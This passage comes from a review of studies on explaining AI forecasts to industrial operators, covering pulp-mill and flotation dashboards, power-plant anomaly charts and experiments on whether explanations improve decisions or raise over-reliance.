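- She makes better decisions if the pulp stays in the zone more often, or at lower cost, than it would have with the forecast alone.

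An explanation that succeeds on one outcome may fail on another. An operator may like an explanation but misunderstand it, or rightly believe a forecast but still choose the wrong adjustment. The comparison group also matters, because if operators given a forecast and an explanation do better than operators given neither, the forecast alone may account for the difference.

### Fourteen operators and an importance matrix

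The 2024 evaluation by Zhang and colleagues is the most detailed test of explained forecasts with control-room operators. Eight of the operators worked in copper flotation and six at a pulp digester. In flotation, air bubbles lift copper minerals out of a mixture of ground ore, water and chemicals. A Temporal Fusion Transformer made the forecasts for each process. The dashboard showed the forecast, the precision of past forecasts, a matrix of importance scores for the sensors, and the sensor readings with the model's attention to each time step.

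Each operator first described aloud what the screen seemed to show. This revealed misunderstandings that an introduction by the researchers might have hidden. Most operators did not understand the importance matrix at first, but it guided them towards the high-scoring sensors.

Operators who knew little about AI often assumed that an important input was a cause of the quantity being forecast. At the digester, they were therefore confused about why the kappa number was important for forecasting itself. A model can sensibly use recent values of a slowly changing quantity to forecast the next ones, but this doesn't tell an operator what causes the quantity to change. Other operators understood the matrix but disagreed with its ranking. In flotation, the matrix also included inputs that operators never work with, such as the day of the month.

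Some operators mistook the precision ranges for process limits. An operator who makes this mistake might leave the process alone because the forecast lies inside the range, even though the range only describes the model's past errors.

Most participants also thought the model adjusted the important variables by itself to improve the results. A few believed it could act directly on the plant by changing the reagents or the H-factor, a measure that combines cooking time and temperature. Zhang and colleagues suggest that operators were thinking of the automatic controls they already use. They warn that an operator with this belief may become passive or hesitate to give feedback for fear of disturbing the process.

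The team concluded that feature importance alone could not give operators explanations suited to the person and the situation. Some problems look easy to fix. Designers could label the precision ranges more clearly, remove the day of the month and state on the screen that the model only forecasts. They could also let operators plot several sensors together, since participants had to remember one reading while scrolling to the next. It is harder to stop operators from confusing importance with cause, because they look for causes in all their other work.

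One of the team's suggestions for building trust is risky. The team argues that operators can assess a forecast better when the explanation features the variables they consider essential, even if the model relies on others. Such an explanation would feel familiar, but it would hide the cases in which the model has learned something wrong.

The paper describes feature importance as a post-hoc technique, but the scores came from the Temporal Fusion Transformer's own weights, so the results are only indirect evidence about SHAP or LIME. A SHAP score has a sign and a unit, so a display could show that wood moisture raised the forecast by two kappa units, which may be easier to understand than a bare weight. Operators could still mistake that contribution to the forecast for a cause in the process. The weights may also have been unreliable. In the tests with planted events, this type of model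 located the important readings little better than chance, so some of the operators who disagreed with the ranking may have been right.

### Predicting a hidden forecast

*Assessing Explainability in Time Series Models* (Brorsson, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports the forward simulation from the same sessions. A facilitator covered the forecast with a sheet of paper and left the explanations visible. The operator then pointed to where they thought the forecast would be and said how far it would rise or fall.

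Only two of seven digester operators and two of six flotation operators used the importance or attention scores to do this. (Elsewhere, the paper gives different group sizes, six and eight.) The four who used the scores had shown a better understanding of them earlier in the session. The others looked at the sensors they normally rely on and predicted the process itself.

The test is hard to interpret because, when a model forecasts the kappa number well, an experienced operator who also predicts it well will match the model without learning anything from the explanation. Brorsson and colleagues therefore recommend hiding a mix of right and wrong forecasts. An operator who can tell that the model will forecast 34 when the actual kappa number will be 30 has understood the model. The paper does not report how close the operators' predictions were, so the result shows which information they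 used but not whether it helped.

All eight flotation operators struggled to find the information they needed. Several follow-up questions revealed that the display lacked sensors they normally consider. The attention scores for individual time steps mostly repeated what the matrix showed. Each session ended with a questionnaire on a five-point scale, but the paper doesn't report the scores.

### Dashboards after the matrix

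ABB and the mining company Boliden developed the later flotation dashboard in the EXPLAIN Project's guidebook. In place of the matrix, it shows an uncertainty band around the forecast, similar past situations, sensor trends and a list of models to choose from.

Some operators understood the uncertainty band better than others. They found the sensor overview more useful than the list of models, though they liked comparing forecasts from different models. They found past cases helpful, as did operators in the five-operator test at Södra, but the dashboard drew the old trends over the current ones, which could be confusing. The guidebook does not report how many operators took part or how many misunderstood the band, so the results can guide a redesign but cannot show how common each problem is.

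In *EXplainable AI Interfaces with (and for) Expert Operators*, Hashmati, Wärnberg and colleagues (2025) involved pulp-mill operators in designing the interface. They interviewed five operators in the control room, then held workshops with six, who changed or discarded paper designs. Three other operators tested the resulting prototype for about 45 minutes each.

The main aim was to find ways for operators to correct the model. Operators in the workshops saw little point in rating forecasts because, as one put it, "you do not directly benefit from it". They preferred a graph where they could place a planned action, such as a change in the H-factor, and immediately see a new forecast. Developers would also learn from these changes what the model had missed. The three operators who tested the graph were generally positive. One said that operators guess a lot today and could use it to try things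 out.

However, if the graph simply feeds the planned action into a forecasting model, it has the same weaknesses as other what-ifs of this kind. The model may have learned the operators' habits, and its 90-minute horizon is too short to show the full effect of an adjustment. Hashmati and colleagues tested it on hypothetical scenarios, so they could not have detected either weakness.

### A warmer reception at a power plant

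Operators at the Boxberg power plant in Germany were much more enthusiastic about importance scores. In *XAI for Anomaly Analysis by Power Plant Operators*, Dix, Koltermann and colleagues describe a dashboard they built for a network that detects unusual plant conditions. The network is trained on normal operation to reproduce the current readings, and a large error means a signal is behaving unusually. A ring chart shows each signal's share of the total error.

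Five operators rated each part of the dashboard from 0 ("not helpful at all") to 4 ("absolutely helpful") in interviews of about 15 minutes. Their experience ranged from a few months to 40 years. They rated the ring chart highest. Operators said it would help them decide where to send a colleague to look for the fault. They also valued a chart of actual against expected readings, and a list of related alarms, which they would otherwise have to search for by hand.

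The difference from Sweden probably has several causes. Staff can check a signal's share of an anomaly by inspecting the equipment it points to, but a weight in a kappa forecast gives them nothing as definite to check. Dix and colleagues also presented the dashboard to the whole group before asking for ratings, while the Swedish operators had to make sense of theirs alone. Someone who has just heard a clear presentation may rate a chart highly but still misread it on a night shift.

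The dashboard ran on exported data and was not connected to the plant. Nobody tested whether it helped operators find faults faster or recognise false alarms, although its stated purpose was to help them tell true anomalies from false ones. The ratings do not cover the short text summaries of each anomaly, which were added later at the operators' suggestion.

### Approval and behaviour

Studies outside the process industry show that people can rate explanations highly without making better decisions. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), participants valued the explanations, and measurements of their visual attention confirmed that they looked at them. But the explanations did not significantly change how often participants accepted the AI's recommendations or how confident they were. The paper compares this result with research on "placebic" explanations,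 in which any justification raises trust, whatever its content.

*The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (2025) compares three kinds of explanation for predictions about business processes. Counterfactuals improved task performance, but users found them less satisfying and less simple. Importance scores somewhat reduced agreement with the AI when its accuracy was low, which is desirable. None of the three changed people's confidence in their decisions.

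A plant that chose explanations by survey could therefore reject the most useful one. The same caution applies to the TSXplain survey, in which 13 people rated how convincing the texts were.

### Experiments with sensor data

To measure how explanations affect decisions, researchers need cases with known answers, including some in which the AI is wrong. *An Empirical Study on Automation Transparency* (Rajabiyazdi, Jamieson and Quispe G., 2021) reports such an experiment on hydraulic equipment with 24 chemical engineering students, ten of whom had worked in process operations. A decision aid used sensor readings to estimate whether a valve, pump or cooler was working normally, malfunctioning slightly or failing.

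Each student judged 48 cases in four blocks of 12. One block showed only the aid's estimate and the supporting data. The other three added the weight of each input, the if-then rules behind the estimate, or both. The aid was wrong in eight cases, either because it used inputs it should have ignored or because it gave too much weight to an unreliable reading. Showing the weights should have made these errors easy to see.

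The explanations did not significantly change the share of correct estimates, how often people followed the aid when it was right, or how often they rejected it when it was wrong. Trust, confidence, workload and response time did not change significantly either.

This does not show that the explanations were useless. Each student saw only two wrong estimates per block, so the results are imprecise. If students rejected half of the wrong estimates when they had no explanation, the 95% confidence interval for their rejection rate with the weights version would run from about 37% to 77%. Training had also taught the students to calculate the correct answer from five readings, so they could manage without an explanation. An operator has no such calculation for checking a neural forecast.

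More recent experiments on diagnosing faults give better results. In *Effects of Explanations and Accuracy on Human Performance and Trust*, Dutta, Josan and colleagues (2025) assigned each of 30 people to an AI agent of low, medium or high accuracy, and each person worked with it once with explanations and once without. With explanations, participants performed better and reported more trust, more confidence and better awareness of the situation.

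The agent's accuracy affected performance but had no significant effect on trust. With about ten people at each level, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. But if trust does rise with explanations and not with accuracy, explanations will encourage people to follow poor models as well as good ones.

The same group ran a second experiment on simulated spacecraft faults, varying how uncertain the diagnosis was (Dutta, Josan and colleagues, 2026, *Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?*). They compared a basic explanation, which described likelihoods in words, with an advanced one, which gave numbers and detailed justifications. Performance fell when uncertainty was high, and the advanced explanation helped most in those cases. This supports giving more detail when a forecast is doubtful. The benefit may have come from the numbers, the justifications or both, because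 the experiment didn't test these separately.

Studies set in control rooms have been further from testing explanations on their own. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) reports an experiment on a simulated formaldehyde plant with 92 participants, mostly chemical engineering students, split into four equal groups. Each group had a different level of support, and only one had an AI decision aid. This design can test AI support as a whole, but isolating the effect of the explanations would require another group that received the same AI advice without the reasons for it.

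*Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants* (Cho and Lee, 2026) describes a display that gives possible diagnoses, the reasons for each and a check for faulty instruments. Cho and Lee designed and implemented the display but did not test it with operators. *Demonstration and Evaluation of Explainable and Trustworthy Predictive Technology for Condition-based Maintenance* describes studies of a maintenance tool with nuclear experts, aimed at building trust. A tool can build trust without helping staff to recognise a wrong prediction.

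### Factory inspectors with heatmaps

The strongest evidence that explanations can improve industrial decisions comes from images, not time series. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 48 workers at a Siemens factory in Switzerland, who had an average of 13.8 years' experience. Each worker had 35 minutes to approve or reject 200 circuit boards from pictures, 28 of which showed defective boards.

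Every worker saw a picture of a faultless board and a quality score from the AI. Some workers, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap marking where the AI suspected a defect. Both groups saw the same scores, so any difference between them came from the heatmap. In a second experiment with the same design, 113 radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 X-rays.

The table gives percentages. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of normal images and the share of abnormal images that people classified correctly.

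| | Workers, score only | Workers, with heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6 | 96.3 | 79.1 | 83.8 |
| Followed the AI when it was right | 93.5 | 98.6 | 72.4 | 82.1 |
| Overruled the AI when it was wrong | 86.4 | 96.9 | 57.7 | 50.8 |

The AI alone reached 95.6% on the circuit boards. Workers who saw only its score therefore did worse than the AI alone, mainly because they overruled it when it was right. With the heatmap, 73.1% of workers beat the AI, and they took no longer, at about five seconds per picture.

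The result for wrong AI verdicts is less certain than the overall gain. The published accuracy figures imply that the AI was wrong on only five of the 200 boards, so all the evidence about overruling it comes from those five. Other mistakes might have been harder to spot.

A heatmap is also much easier to check than a forecast. The worker compares the marked spot with the faultless board and sees whether a component is missing. Untrained people recruited online improved by 6.3 percentage points, almost as much as the factory workers, who improved by 7.7, so much of the benefit probably came from showing people where to look. When a display gives wood moisture as the reason for a high kappa forecast, the operator can check the moisture reading but not whether the pulp will be out of range in three hours.

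Fok and Weld argue that an explanation helps only if it lets people verify the AI's recommendation, but *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) rejects this as a general rule. Even a plain summary of the model's accuracy can improve decisions if it tells people when to rely more on their own knowledge. For example, an operator might trust her own reading of the trends when the model has a poor record in the current operating mode. The Swedish operators generally did not use the precision display in this way, so the information would need to be presented more clearly.

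### More reliance on wrong outputs

An explanation can raise average performance and still make people worse at catching the AI's mistakes, as happened with the radiologists. With heatmaps, they overruled 50.8% of the AI's wrong verdicts, compared with 57.7% without. They followed the AI more often whether it was right or wrong, and their accuracy improved because the AI was usually right.

The accuracy figures imply that the AI was wrong on five of the 50 X-rays. With heatmaps, each radiologist therefore accepted, on average, about 4.4 more correct verdicts and about 0.35 more wrong ones. That is a clear gain if both kinds of error are equally harmful, and the heatmaps would do net harm only if accepting a wrong verdict were more than about 13 times as harmful as rejecting a correct one. The difference can be that large in a plant, where accepting a false all-clear may lead to a wrecked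 compressor, while rejecting a true one may lead only to an unnecessary inspection.

The heatmaps helped factory workers catch mistakes but did not help radiologists do so, perhaps because a lesion on an X-ray is harder to confirm by eye than a missing component. Forecasts are also hard to confirm by eye. An operator who sees a plausible list of sensors but cannot check the forecast may become more willing to accept it.

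Broader research does not consistently show whether explanations help or hurt. According to *Explanations are a Means to an End*, experiments and a meta-analysis have found little evidence that explanations improve decisions or reliance. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) cites many studies that report better decisions, but also documents over-reliance and effects that run counter to people's actual performance. Some of this disagreement may come from what the studies compared. Senoner and colleagues point out that several earlier studies with experts compared people using explained AI with people working alone, so they can't separate the effect of the explanation from that of the AI.

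### Shutdowns, losses and incidents

The table shows the outcomes that the main studies report. Interviews and ratings can show what people think they understand, but researchers have to give them a task to see how they use it.

| Study | Participants | Liking or trust | Understanding | Predicting the output | Reliance when right and wrong | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues; Brorsson and colleagues | 14 operators | Interviews | Observation and interviews | Which information 13 of them used | No | No |
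| EXPLAIN Project, flotation dashboard | Operators, number not given | Yes | Yes, without counts | No | No | No |
| Hashmati and colleagues, prototype test | 3 operators | Interviews | Interviews | No | No | No |
| Dix and colleagues | 5 operators | Ratings | No | No | No | No |
| Rajabiyazdi and colleagues | 24 students | Questionnaire | No | No | Yes | Condition of equipment |
| Dutta and colleagues, 2025 | 30 people | Questionnaire | No | No | No | Correct diagnoses and time |
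| Senoner and colleagues | 48 workers; 113 radiologists | No | No | No | Yes | Defects; lung lesions |

None of these studies measured shutdowns, lost production or incidents. The plant studies also did not compare operators who had an explained forecast with operators who had the same forecast without an explanation. ABB employees took part in all of them.

Shutdowns are rare, so measuring directly whether explanations reduce them would take a long time. Suppose a plant has four unnecessary stops a year and explanations would cut that to two. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need about 12 plant-years with explanations and 12 without. That is more data than a single mill could collect, but a company with many similar plants could do it.

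The effects of smaller decisions can be measured sooner. A pulp mill could show the explanations only during randomly chosen periods, such as single days, and record how long the kappa number stays in its target range and how often operators adjust the digester. Because adjustments take hours to act, each period would have to be long enough to keep decisions made in one from affecting results in the next.

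A training simulator is a better place to test explanations for rare and dangerous faults. Dix and colleagues interviewed the Boxberg operators at a simulator and training centre during their regular training. At such a centre, researchers could give half of the operators forecasts with explanations and the other half the same forecasts without them, including many wrong forecasts. They could then record who stops the simulated plant and whether they were right to stop it.
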